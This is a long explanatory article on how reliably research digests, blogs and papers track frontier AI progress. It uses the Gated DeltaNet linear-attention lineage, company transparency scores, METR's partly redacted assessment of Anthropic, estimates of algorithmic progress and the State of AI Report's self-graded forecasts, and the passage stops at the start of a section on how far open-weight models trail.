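# How reliably research digests, blog posts and peer-reviewed papers track progress in frontier AI

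## What are research digests, and what would it mean for them to track the frontier?

A research digest is any publication that selects and summarises other people's AI research, such as a newsletter, an annual report, a social-media thread or a survey article on a blog. Researchers post new papers faster than anyone can read them, so many people who follow AI know most of its results only from digests. What these readers believe about a result depends on how it reached the digest and what the digest's writer did with it.

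The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. A digest tracks the frontier to the extent that someone who reads only the digest has a correct and current idea of those models. Architecture, the structure of a model's computation, is a useful test case because outsiders can sometimes check what a digest says about it. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the files show the architecture.

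### Transformers, and one change to them

Almost every leading language model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and blends their contents using these weights, so information about a name at the start of a paragraph can reach a pronoun near the end. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's numbers separately. Many recent models divide this part into "experts" and run only a few for each token, so their makers quote two sizes, total and active.

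An architecture modification changes this arrangement. In a clean experiment, the data, training method and model size stay the same, but companies building a product usually change several things at once.

The modification to follow here concerns the cost of attention. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, and the model must also store something for every token it has read. Linear attention replaces that growing store with a memory of fixed size. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed a version called Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory $S$ at each token $t$ like this:

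$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

For each new token the model computes a key $k_t$, roughly a label, and a value $v_t$, the content to store under it. It multiplies everything in the memory by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. It then reads out what the memory holds under the key and moves that entry towards the new value by a fraction $\beta_t$. The memory empties when $\alpha_t$ is near 0, which is useful when a text changes subject, and when $\alpha_t$ is near 1 the model edits one entry and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

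*Beyond Standard LLMs*, a digest article by Sebastian Raschka from late 2025, gives simplified formulas for the memory saved. For one attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel) with a width of 128, full attention stores 256 numbers per token, or about 26 million after 100,000 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet memory holds 16,384 numbers at any length. A fixed memory eventually fills up and its entries become hard to tell apart, so developers tend to keep some full attention. A common layout repeats three linear layers followed by one full-attention layer.

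### From experiment to digest

Yang and colleagues trained all the models in their main comparison at 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens and with the same optimiser settings. On six tasks that require finding information in a supplied text, Gated DeltaNet alone averaged 30.6% accuracy, against 37.0% for a standard transformer. Two hybrids that added sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, reached 39.0% and 40.1%. However, the researchers cut the test texts to about 2,000 tokens, roughly the width of the window, so the hybrids' attention layers could cover the whole text. At this point, only Yang and colleagues had checked these results.

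They posted the paper in December 2024 on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers put their preprints, which are papers that have not passed peer review. A moderator there quickly checks a submission's subject area and scholarly character and, according to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page, does nothing if it looks acceptable. Nobody at this stage assesses whether the results are right. Survey papers now face stricter screening than original results. The news site The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section accepts them only after outside peer review, because AI tools have made them so easy to mass-produce.

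Reviewers for ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, then read the paper, and Yang and colleagues presented it there as a poster on 25 April 2025. Conference reviewers judge whether a method is new, the comparisons are sensible and the evidence supports the conclusions. They do not ordinarily retrain the models, and their decisions depend partly on luck.

In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. The announcement on Alibaba Cloud's blog, *Qwen3-Next*, cites "systematic experiments" and claims that the mixture "consistently outperforms any monolithic architecture", but it does not show the experiments. The hybrids in the ICLR paper's main tables were a different mixture that used sliding windows, so the paper's peer review did not validate Qwen3-Next's design.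 The model also had a new arrangement of experts, new normalisation and a new prediction method, so its good scores do not show how much the attention change contributed.

In the digest that followed, Raschka explained the mechanism, drew the layer layout and wrote simplified code, which together make the idea far easier to grasp than the paper does. Raschka was also the article's main checker, followed by its readers. One reader pointed out that a line of the code gave the gate the wrong shape, and Raschka agreed. The article also makes a smaller mistake in dating Qwen3-Next to August. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running models, announced support for it on 11 September.

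Social media leaves out more detail, as it did with the method's successor. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) proposed separate controls for erasing and writing, and tested them at 1.3 billion parameters. They submitted the preprint on 22 May. By 23 May, someone on X had asked whether this was the new state of the art in linear attention, and Backlist's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) had picked up the post. Backlist is a daily digest that uses a language model to score the posts in one person's timeline. Its one-line takeaway, that the new model "improves memory editing", omits the size of the models and the methods they beat.

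The kinds of source along this route differ most in what a reader can verify:

| Source | Who checks it before it appears | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed paper | The authors, then a few reviewers | Method, set-up and full results; often code |
| Preprint | The authors, then a moderator for topic and form | The same, without the reviewers' judgement |
| Company technical report | The company | The experiments it chose to print; for open-weight models, the design itself |
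| Researcher's blog | The writer | The reasoning; first-hand experience mostly on trust |
| Digest | The writer or editor | Whether the summary matches the work it links to |
| Thread | The person posting | Usually one claim and a link |

The rows are not ranked. In *Blog Posts and Research Papers*, Irpan argued that readers hold papers to a higher burden of proof, which makes it harder to speculate in a paper. Bloggers are freer to say where a field stands and where it is going, which may be just what a reader wants to know and which experiments can seldom settle. Irpan also thought the core idea of a typical paper often fits in a few paragraphs. If so, a short digest can convey the idea well, though the conditions under which the result holds are easier to lose.

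### Three claims that sound alike

A digest that calls Gated DeltaNet a promising replacement for attention might be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that someone has proposed it, that it works better than a well-tuned version of attention, or that frontier models use it.

A paper is enough to show that someone proposed a method, so a digest could safely report the proposal in Gated DeltaNet-2 from the day the paper appeared.

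Superiority is much harder to show, because the existing method, or baseline, has to get as much care as the new one. Yang and colleagues gave every model the same settings, but settings that suit one design can handicap another. On everyday reasoning questions, their Gated DeltaNet averaged 55.3% and their transformer 52.3%. A separate group, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention in varying proportions for *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. At 340 million parameters, on a similar but not identical set of questions, their best Gated DeltaNet model averaged 44.2% and their transformer 44.4%. The two studies differ in model size and training, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it does suggest that the lead depends on conditions. Wang and colleagues also found that adding full-attention layers clearly improved recall,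 and they recommended between three and six linear layers for each full one, which supports the layout Qwen3-Next adopted two months later.

Alibaba's own comparison appeared in August 2026, eleven months after the announcement that had claimed the advantage. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) compared three models of 25 billion parameters that differed in their attention layers. Full attention averaged 49.87% over nine benchmarks, a sliding-window hybrid 51.15% and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 53.81%. This is the best of the evidence because the models are larger and their training was matched, but it rests on one trained model per design, and the team cautions that the results do not isolate which component causes each improvement. The rival Kimi Team had implicitly disputed Alibaba's claim in *Kimi Linear*, a technical report of October 2025, writing that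 its own hybrid beat full attention under fair comparisons "for the first time". If that was right, Alibaba's claim of the month before either had not rested on a fair comparison or had not covered the same range of tests.

Some weaknesses also become clear only after later training phases or at larger scale. When the Qwen Team removed word-order information from the full-attention layers, it made little difference during the main phase of training. After the later phases, the altered model was much more likely to generate text without ever stopping. MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, reported a similar pattern in its own hybrid, which used a different linear method. Small versions matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, but larger ones had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must chain several facts together. MiniMax went back to full attention for its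 M2 model.

Outsiders can check whether a frontier model uses a particular method if its weights are open. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba's models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 use the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, with Gated DeltaNet in 36 of the newest model's 48 layers. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, announced that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 "is built on Kimi Delta Attention", a refinement of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined K3's configuration file, which assigns 69 of the 93 layers to Kimi Delta Attention and lists the other 24 by number. No such file is public for closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

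A company's use of a method doesn't prove that the method is better, because the company may accept slightly worse answers for a much cheaper model. Alibaba advertised more than ten times the throughput of an earlier model on long inputs, and for some buyers that alone would be enough. MiniMax's rejection of linear attention doesn't prove that the method fails, either, because its reasons included immature software for running it at scale, a problem the company expected to be solvable.

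### Four tests of tracking

Coverage is the share of frontier models and important results that a digest mentions. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* held 102 models in September 2026. It included no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models were GPT-2 and the open-weight gpt-oss models, because the companies keep their other designs secret. The number of entries in a digest is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers the frontier.

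Selection is whether a digest picked the work that later mattered, which becomes clear only with time. *Beyond Standard LLMs* featured four alternatives to the usual design: linear-attention hybrids, text diffusion, code world models and small recursive transformers. Raschka also wondered whether Moonshot would use linear attention in Kimi K3, and the following July it did. That was one good call, but a proper judgment of a digest's selection would also count the picks that went nowhere and the important work it missed.

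Fidelity is agreement with the source, including its conditions and doubts. Responses to the MiniMax post show how hard this is. MiniMax wrote that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, complained that within days people online had read this as the death of efficient attention. Scholak builds such systems for a living and was reading carefully, but the correction also contains a slip, at least when compared with MiniMax's English text. It describes MiniMax converting a finished full-attention model into a linear hybrid and losing accuracy. In the English post, that conversion experiment involved sliding-window attention, and the linear hybrid's problems were a separate matter.

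Timeliness is the delay between an event and a digest's account of it, so it depends on which event is chosen. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* described the model a day after its release. *Beyond Standard LLMs* covered Gated DeltaNet most of a year after the preprint, but within about two months of the release of Qwen3-Next, which uses it. A digest that covered the preprint immediately, in December 2024, would have been faster, but could have reported only a proposal with results at 1.3 billion parameters.

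## How much of frontier progress can outsiders see?

A digest can report only what is public, and the companies that build frontier models decide most of what becomes public. Even a writer who reads every paper the day it appears and quotes it accurately faces this limit. How much it matters depends on how much the companies withhold and whether progress comes from what they withhold.

### What companies disclose about their models

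The most systematic measurement is a yearly scorecard, most recently *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which graded 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. Seven companies supplied their own answers, and the researchers compiled answers for the other six, mostly from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

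The average score was just over 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. It is hard to tell how much of that fall came from companies becoming more secretive, because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were altered and 55 were new. The researchers deliberately made some stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to state which capabilities it specifically trained for. The researchers also added the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek to the index, and fewer companies wrote their own reports, which tend to score about twice as high as those the researchers compile.

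Comparing only the nine companies graded in both years removes one of these problems. Seven of their scores fell, including OpenAI's (from 49 to 35) and Meta's (from 60 to 31), while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Individual answers are better evidence of a real decline in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Some companies have clearly become more secretive, but the 18-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

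For anyone following architecture, four of the indicators matter more than the average. They cover a model's basic properties, a detailed description of its architecture, the earlier models it derives from, and the time and compute it needs to run a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. A company that scored zero may still have disclosed some details, because the basic indicator gives a point only for disclosing every item on a list that includes size and architecture. Anthropic scored one of the four, and the published totals imply that it was for naming earlier models. They also imply that the only companies to describe their architecture in detail were the five whose flagship models had open weights.

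Google told the researchers that details of compute and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can satisfy nearly every indicator, but IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, so it may have had much less to protect than a frontier developer. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed the least about training compute for the models thought to have used the most.

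Some information is public but hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found relevant material they had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed material they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant documents that looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings. A diligent digest writer could recover some of this scattered material, but the agent found almost nothing about data or compute that the researchers had missed.

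### What they publish, and what evaluators may publish

Research papers are the other main source of information, and many AI companies write none. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist known for studying unreliable research, and colleagues released a study of 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than $1 billion. They looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role. According to an account on the blog Roughly Daily, they found 2,077, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none, while the top 5% received over 90% of the citations, including nearly 40% for OpenAI alone.

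These figures describe young AI companies better than they describe the frontier. Many of the 317 sell products built on other companies' models and may have no research to withhold. The study covers only start-ups, so it excludes large established developers such as Google and Meta. Citations also accumulate for years, so much of OpenAI's share probably comes from papers it published when it was more open. Most importantly, the researchers didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where companies now announce many of their models. For example, Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3-Next would not have counted even if Alibaba had been in the sample.

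Companies that do publish may also delay their papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Even if a digest covers such a paper within a day of its release, the digest's readers learn of the idea at least half a year late.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but usually on conditions. Reuters reported in October 2026 that laboratories were trying to control what evaluators publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave assessors early versions of GPT-5 Thinking. Evaluators could publish without the company's approval if they had independently tested the released version. Paying customers can test that version too, so this permission adds little to what outsiders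 could learn anyway. A company can also refuse access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

The clearest example of restricted evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It spent over eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying how fast the company's models were improving. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that on well-specified tasks the models were probably improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not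 have surprised them. One calculation using Anthropic's own index of capability scores gave 1.9 times, but METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that either the earlier scores of Anthropic's models had been too low or these models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Outsiders can read these conclusions but cannot redo most of the reasoning. The terms of access let Anthropic remove non-public information from the report and let METR disclose that information had been removed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents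 might have reached a different number. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. It helps that METR took no payment from Anthropic and listed what it couldn't discuss.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a value above two plausible, although it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed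 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A digest that quoted the public report word for word in August would still have given readers the wrong impression.

### How much of the progress is architectural?

If architecture accounted for most progress, the secrecy of closed developers about it would be the main gap in what digests can report. To find its share, researchers first need a measure of progress that separates better methods from larger budgets. The usual one is the fall in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that an old training method $A$ reaches some score with compute $C$. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method $A'$ is the factor $f(C)$ for which

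$$\text{performance}\left(A', \frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = \text{performance}(A, C)$$

A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. The gain may depend on $C$, which matters a great deal. Researchers call the fall in required compute algorithmic progress, although many estimates also include the effect of better training data.

One way to estimate how quickly methods improve is to fit a statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many past models. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Ho has since criticised this estimate in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. They had assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at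 any given time, which is false, and correcting for this could make the yearly growth as much as nine times slower. Across all the studies Ho collected, estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 1.1 to 300 times. Ho's own guess, which also counts the later phases of training, is 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The other way is to run experiments. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and removed well-known innovations, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9,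 so adding up the improvements in a year's worth of digest items can overstate progress. Even with published estimates for data and other changes the researchers hadn't tested, the total was only about 76 at this scale, far below 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes whose value grows with compute. Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and combined it with a second change that depends on scale, known as Chinchilla scaling. The standard advice in 2020 was to spend most extra compute on a larger model, but two years later researchers showed that model size and training data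 should grow in equal proportion.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other innovations included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Since the gains multiply, each share is calculated from logarithms: $\log 352 / \log 3360 \approx 0.72$. On these figures, architecture accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress, but almost all of that comes from a single switch that began in 2017. Later kinds of normalisation and position encoding, along with changes to optimisers and schedules, made up only part of the last 12%. The estimate covers innovations only up to 2023, so it excludes hybrids like the one in Qwen3-Next.

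The figure of 352 is also shaky. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, while the 2023 budget is about $10^{22}$. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. Over that distance, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result, and the researchers admit that better tuning might have helped the LSTM. But their basic finding, that an architecture's advantage can grow with scale, doesn't depend on the exact number. It also means small experiments can miss an important architecture, which is a problem for digests because the papers they cover often test new designs at small scale.

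The measured pace of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of expert-based transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead widens with scale, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Two digests could therefore accurately describe the same models, with one reporting rapid algorithmic progress and the other reporting none.

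None of these experiments varied the training data, which may have contributed more than architecture to recent progress. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, use fairly similar algorithms. If efficiency had improved 10 times per year, the gap between them would be about a million-fold. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the progress that remains after subtracting compute, and that calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading.

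Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, tested this more directly. They took a public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With the most compute they used, $10^{19}$ operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings because the oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out any gain from the switch to transformers.

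The exact split is less certain. Multiplying the two gains would give about 44, but Patel and Han measured a yearly gain of 1.57 times for both changes together, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. They also scored the models on fairly easy questions in English, and they note that small models benefit especially from carefully filtered text. They suggest that at larger scale, the main value of new architectures may have been to make big training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Their comparison doesn't count that benefit, or the lower running costs that were much of the appeal of Gated DeltaNet.

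Both studies also concern pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which learn by this method to work through problems at length, was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. Ho found too little public information on these later phases to estimate a trend.

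Architecture therefore accounts for a large share of progress since 2012 as a whole, but probably a modest share in most years since 2017. Digests that concentrate on architecture follow a part of progress that is easier to see than the rest. Companies in the Transparency Index scored 15% on average on the five indicators about training data, such as its size and the languages in it, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero.

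### What can still be inferred from outside

Capability is the most visible part of the frontier because anyone who can use a released model can test it. The companies' own scores need more caution. Twelve of the 13 developers in the index published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. Independent tests with new questions avoid much of this problem, but they come too late for models that companies use internally before release, and they miss models that are never released.

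Scores can also reveal progress in efficiency when someone has a decent estimate of training compute. Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From these and similar models, Ho derives an efficiency improvement of 2 to 5 times per year. The comparison shows that OpenAI's methods improved, but not how much of the improvement came from architecture and how much from data.

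Prices and output speed are public too, but they are harder to interpret. A company can charge less because it found a cheaper architecture, bought better chips, made the model smaller or accepted a lower profit. Speed depends partly on how many customers share the same hardware. A sudden fall in price or jump in speed may suggest that the design has changed, but it is seldom enough to confirm it.

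Outsiders don't have to guess at the architecture of open-weight models. But these models trail the best closed ones by some months, and a company can publish the weights without explaining how it made them. Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored only one of the five points for training data, which they earned by stating its size.

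## How accurate have research digests been?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how accurate AI research digests are. A good one would compare a random sample of items from several digests with their sources, then check a year or two later which results had lasted. The existing evidence is patchier. The team behind one annual report grades its own forecasts, anyone can check Sebastian Raschka's catalogue of architectures against the model files, and various published estimates and verdicts can now be compared with later events. These checks measure different skills, since a digest can describe the present well but forecast badly, or accurately copy a number from a source that turns out to be wrong.

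### An annual report that grades itself

Nathan Benaich, a venture investor, leads the State of AI Report, a slide deck that ran to about 300 slides in 2025. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later the team marks each one a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. By October 2026 it had graded 69 of them, and the State of AI Report (2026) website gives the results by edition:

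| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Forecasts graded | Score, counting a partial as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 45% |
| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 | 57% |

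Full hits alone come to 48%. That figure is hard to judge because no one else forecast the same events. The team argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, and this is fair for some of them. In 2020, for example, it predicted that attention-based networks would move from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) ranks this as probably the most consequential call, and it is also the one most directly about architecture. Other hits were forecasts that little would change: self-driving cars would stay largely in research and development, global AI governance would make limited progress, and NVIDIA's challengers would fail to weaken its position.

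Some predictions were too vague to test. The 2018 edition predicted that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough", and the team marked this correct on the basis of a competition win and a fast training run. Later editions include more thresholds and named events, but "AGI 2027" is the full text of one open forecast for 2027.

The grading can be generous even where the wording is precise. The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), prints every forecast with its verdict and reason, and three of the nine research hits from the 2018 to 2024 editions don't meet their own conditions:

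- The 2021 edition predicted that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The model that earned the hit scored 89.53% against 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters.
- The same edition predicted that agents using transformers would surpass human performance in rich game environments. The reason for the hit is that two projects "make progress in this direction".
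- The 2022 edition predicted a leading language model trained on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, an earlier model. The evidence was a reported figure for GPT-4 that works out at about nine times.

Marking these three as partials would lower the research score for those editions from 63% to 53%. The team says it never edits a forecast after publication, but a note on the scorecard records that the 2024 slides broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" in a forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip company. The team then graded that forecast a hit, partly because cloud companies were building their own chips. Readers can find all these cases only because the team publishes the reasons for its grades, which few other digest writers do.

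Several misses look better in hindsight. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. This didn't happen within the year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The team concludes that its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. The hit rate may therefore slightly understate how useful the report is to someone who reads it to learn where the field is heading.

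Benaich's work as an investor is a different reason for caution. In announcing the latest edition, *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) argues that robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment" and gives four portfolio companies, including Sereact and Wayve, as examples. This is more open than the year before, when Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site. An investor's interests are more likely to affect which topics get space than whether a benchmark score is copied correctly. They also don't always push towards optimism. The 2024 edition predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment roughly doubled, to $3 billion. Professional knowledge of deals didn't produce good forecasts about them either. The investment predictions up to 2024 scored 38%, though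 there were only four.

The record provides almost no evidence on whether the other few hundred slides summarise their sources correctly. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, itself a digest article, describes past editions as "consistently solid". This is an experienced reader's impression, and probably the best evidence available.

### The architecture gallery

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* is easier to check because most of its model cards link to the model's configuration file and technical report, so readers can compare the diagrams with those sources. Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that it began as a way to collect diagrams drawn while working through reports on new models. At one update in 2026, its 93 cards drew on 42 articles and technical reports. When a figure is missing, Raschka marks the field as not available instead of using an estimate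 from another source. For models that also handle images or sound, the gallery usually describes only the part that processes text.

Readers can report mistakes through a public issue tracker, and *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records the main fixes. In May 2026, for example, Raschka redrew the position of the normalisation steps in a model called OLMo 2, and removed a benchmark score from the card for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, because the score belonged to Google's Gemma 4. The log contains few such corrections for so many cards, which is encouraging, but it can only include errors that someone noticed, so it doesn't give an error rate.

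Between April and mid-October 2026, Raschka added 27 newly released models with at least 200 billion parameters to the log. According to the release dates on the cards, 14 of them appeared within a day of release. The slowest, MiniMax M2.7, took 44 days. This is fast for a reference work, partly because Raschka can read a model's design from its configuration file without waiting for anyone to test the model.

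### Which architecture trends arrived?

The gallery can also be used to check digests, including Raschka's own. Between 2023 and 2025, AI newsletters and blogs promoted three changes in particular. The first was mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward part into experts. The second was linear-attention hybrids, like the design in Qwen3-Next. The third was state-space models, which also keep a running memory of fixed size but come from the mathematics of control systems. They became popular after a design called Mamba appeared in December 2023.

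In late November 2026 the gallery held 44 models released that year with at least 200 billion parameters, a rough definition of a flagship.

| Trend | Flagships of 2026 that use it |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 44 of 44 |
| Linear-attention hybrid | 9 of 44 |
| State-space layers | 1 of 44 |

The digests were right about mixture of experts. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* says that every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 has this design, and the count for 2026 supports this. It would have been a risky prediction in mid-2024, when Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, used all its parameters for every token. The size threshold makes the result more likely, because adding experts raises a model's total parameter count with little extra computation per token. The older, dense design is still common among smaller models, including Alibaba's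 Qwen3.8 27B and IBM's Granite 4.1 30B.

Linear attention has spread but has not become the standard. The evidence was mixed at the end of 2025, and *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), a survey from that December, reflected this. Its table of models included Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two hybrids that were not flagships, as well as MiniMax's return to full attention. In February 2026 Alibaba moved the design into its main series with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, one of ten releases from a two-month period that Raschka (2026) described in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Moonshot, Z.ai and the Korean company Upstage followed during the summer. MiniMax did not go back to linear attention. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, in which each token looks at a small selection of the earlier ones. At least 12 other flagships on Raschka's list also use it, including recent models from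 DeepSeek and Tencent. Sparse attention has so far been the more popular way to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and someone who followed only the excitement about linear attention would have missed it.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers, is the only flagship in this count that uses state-space models. The count understates their influence, because the forgetting factor $\alpha_t$ in Gated DeltaNet comes from Mamba-2, and Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet. Including these descendants would raise the total from one to several. A digest writer in 2024 would have been right to predict that other designs would adopt Mamba's ideas, but not that Mamba would replace attention.

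Some of the 44 models share a design, so they don't represent 44 independent decisions. Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code have the same architecture, and Fireworks made its Ember-1 by training Kimi K3 further. Raschka also chose which models to include. The count is reliable for what these models contain, but a small change in the selection could move the share for linear attention by several percentage points.

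### How far do open-weight models trail?

The gallery shows only open-weight models, so its value as a guide to the frontier depends on how far those models lag behind it. Three recent estimates of that lag are fairly similar.

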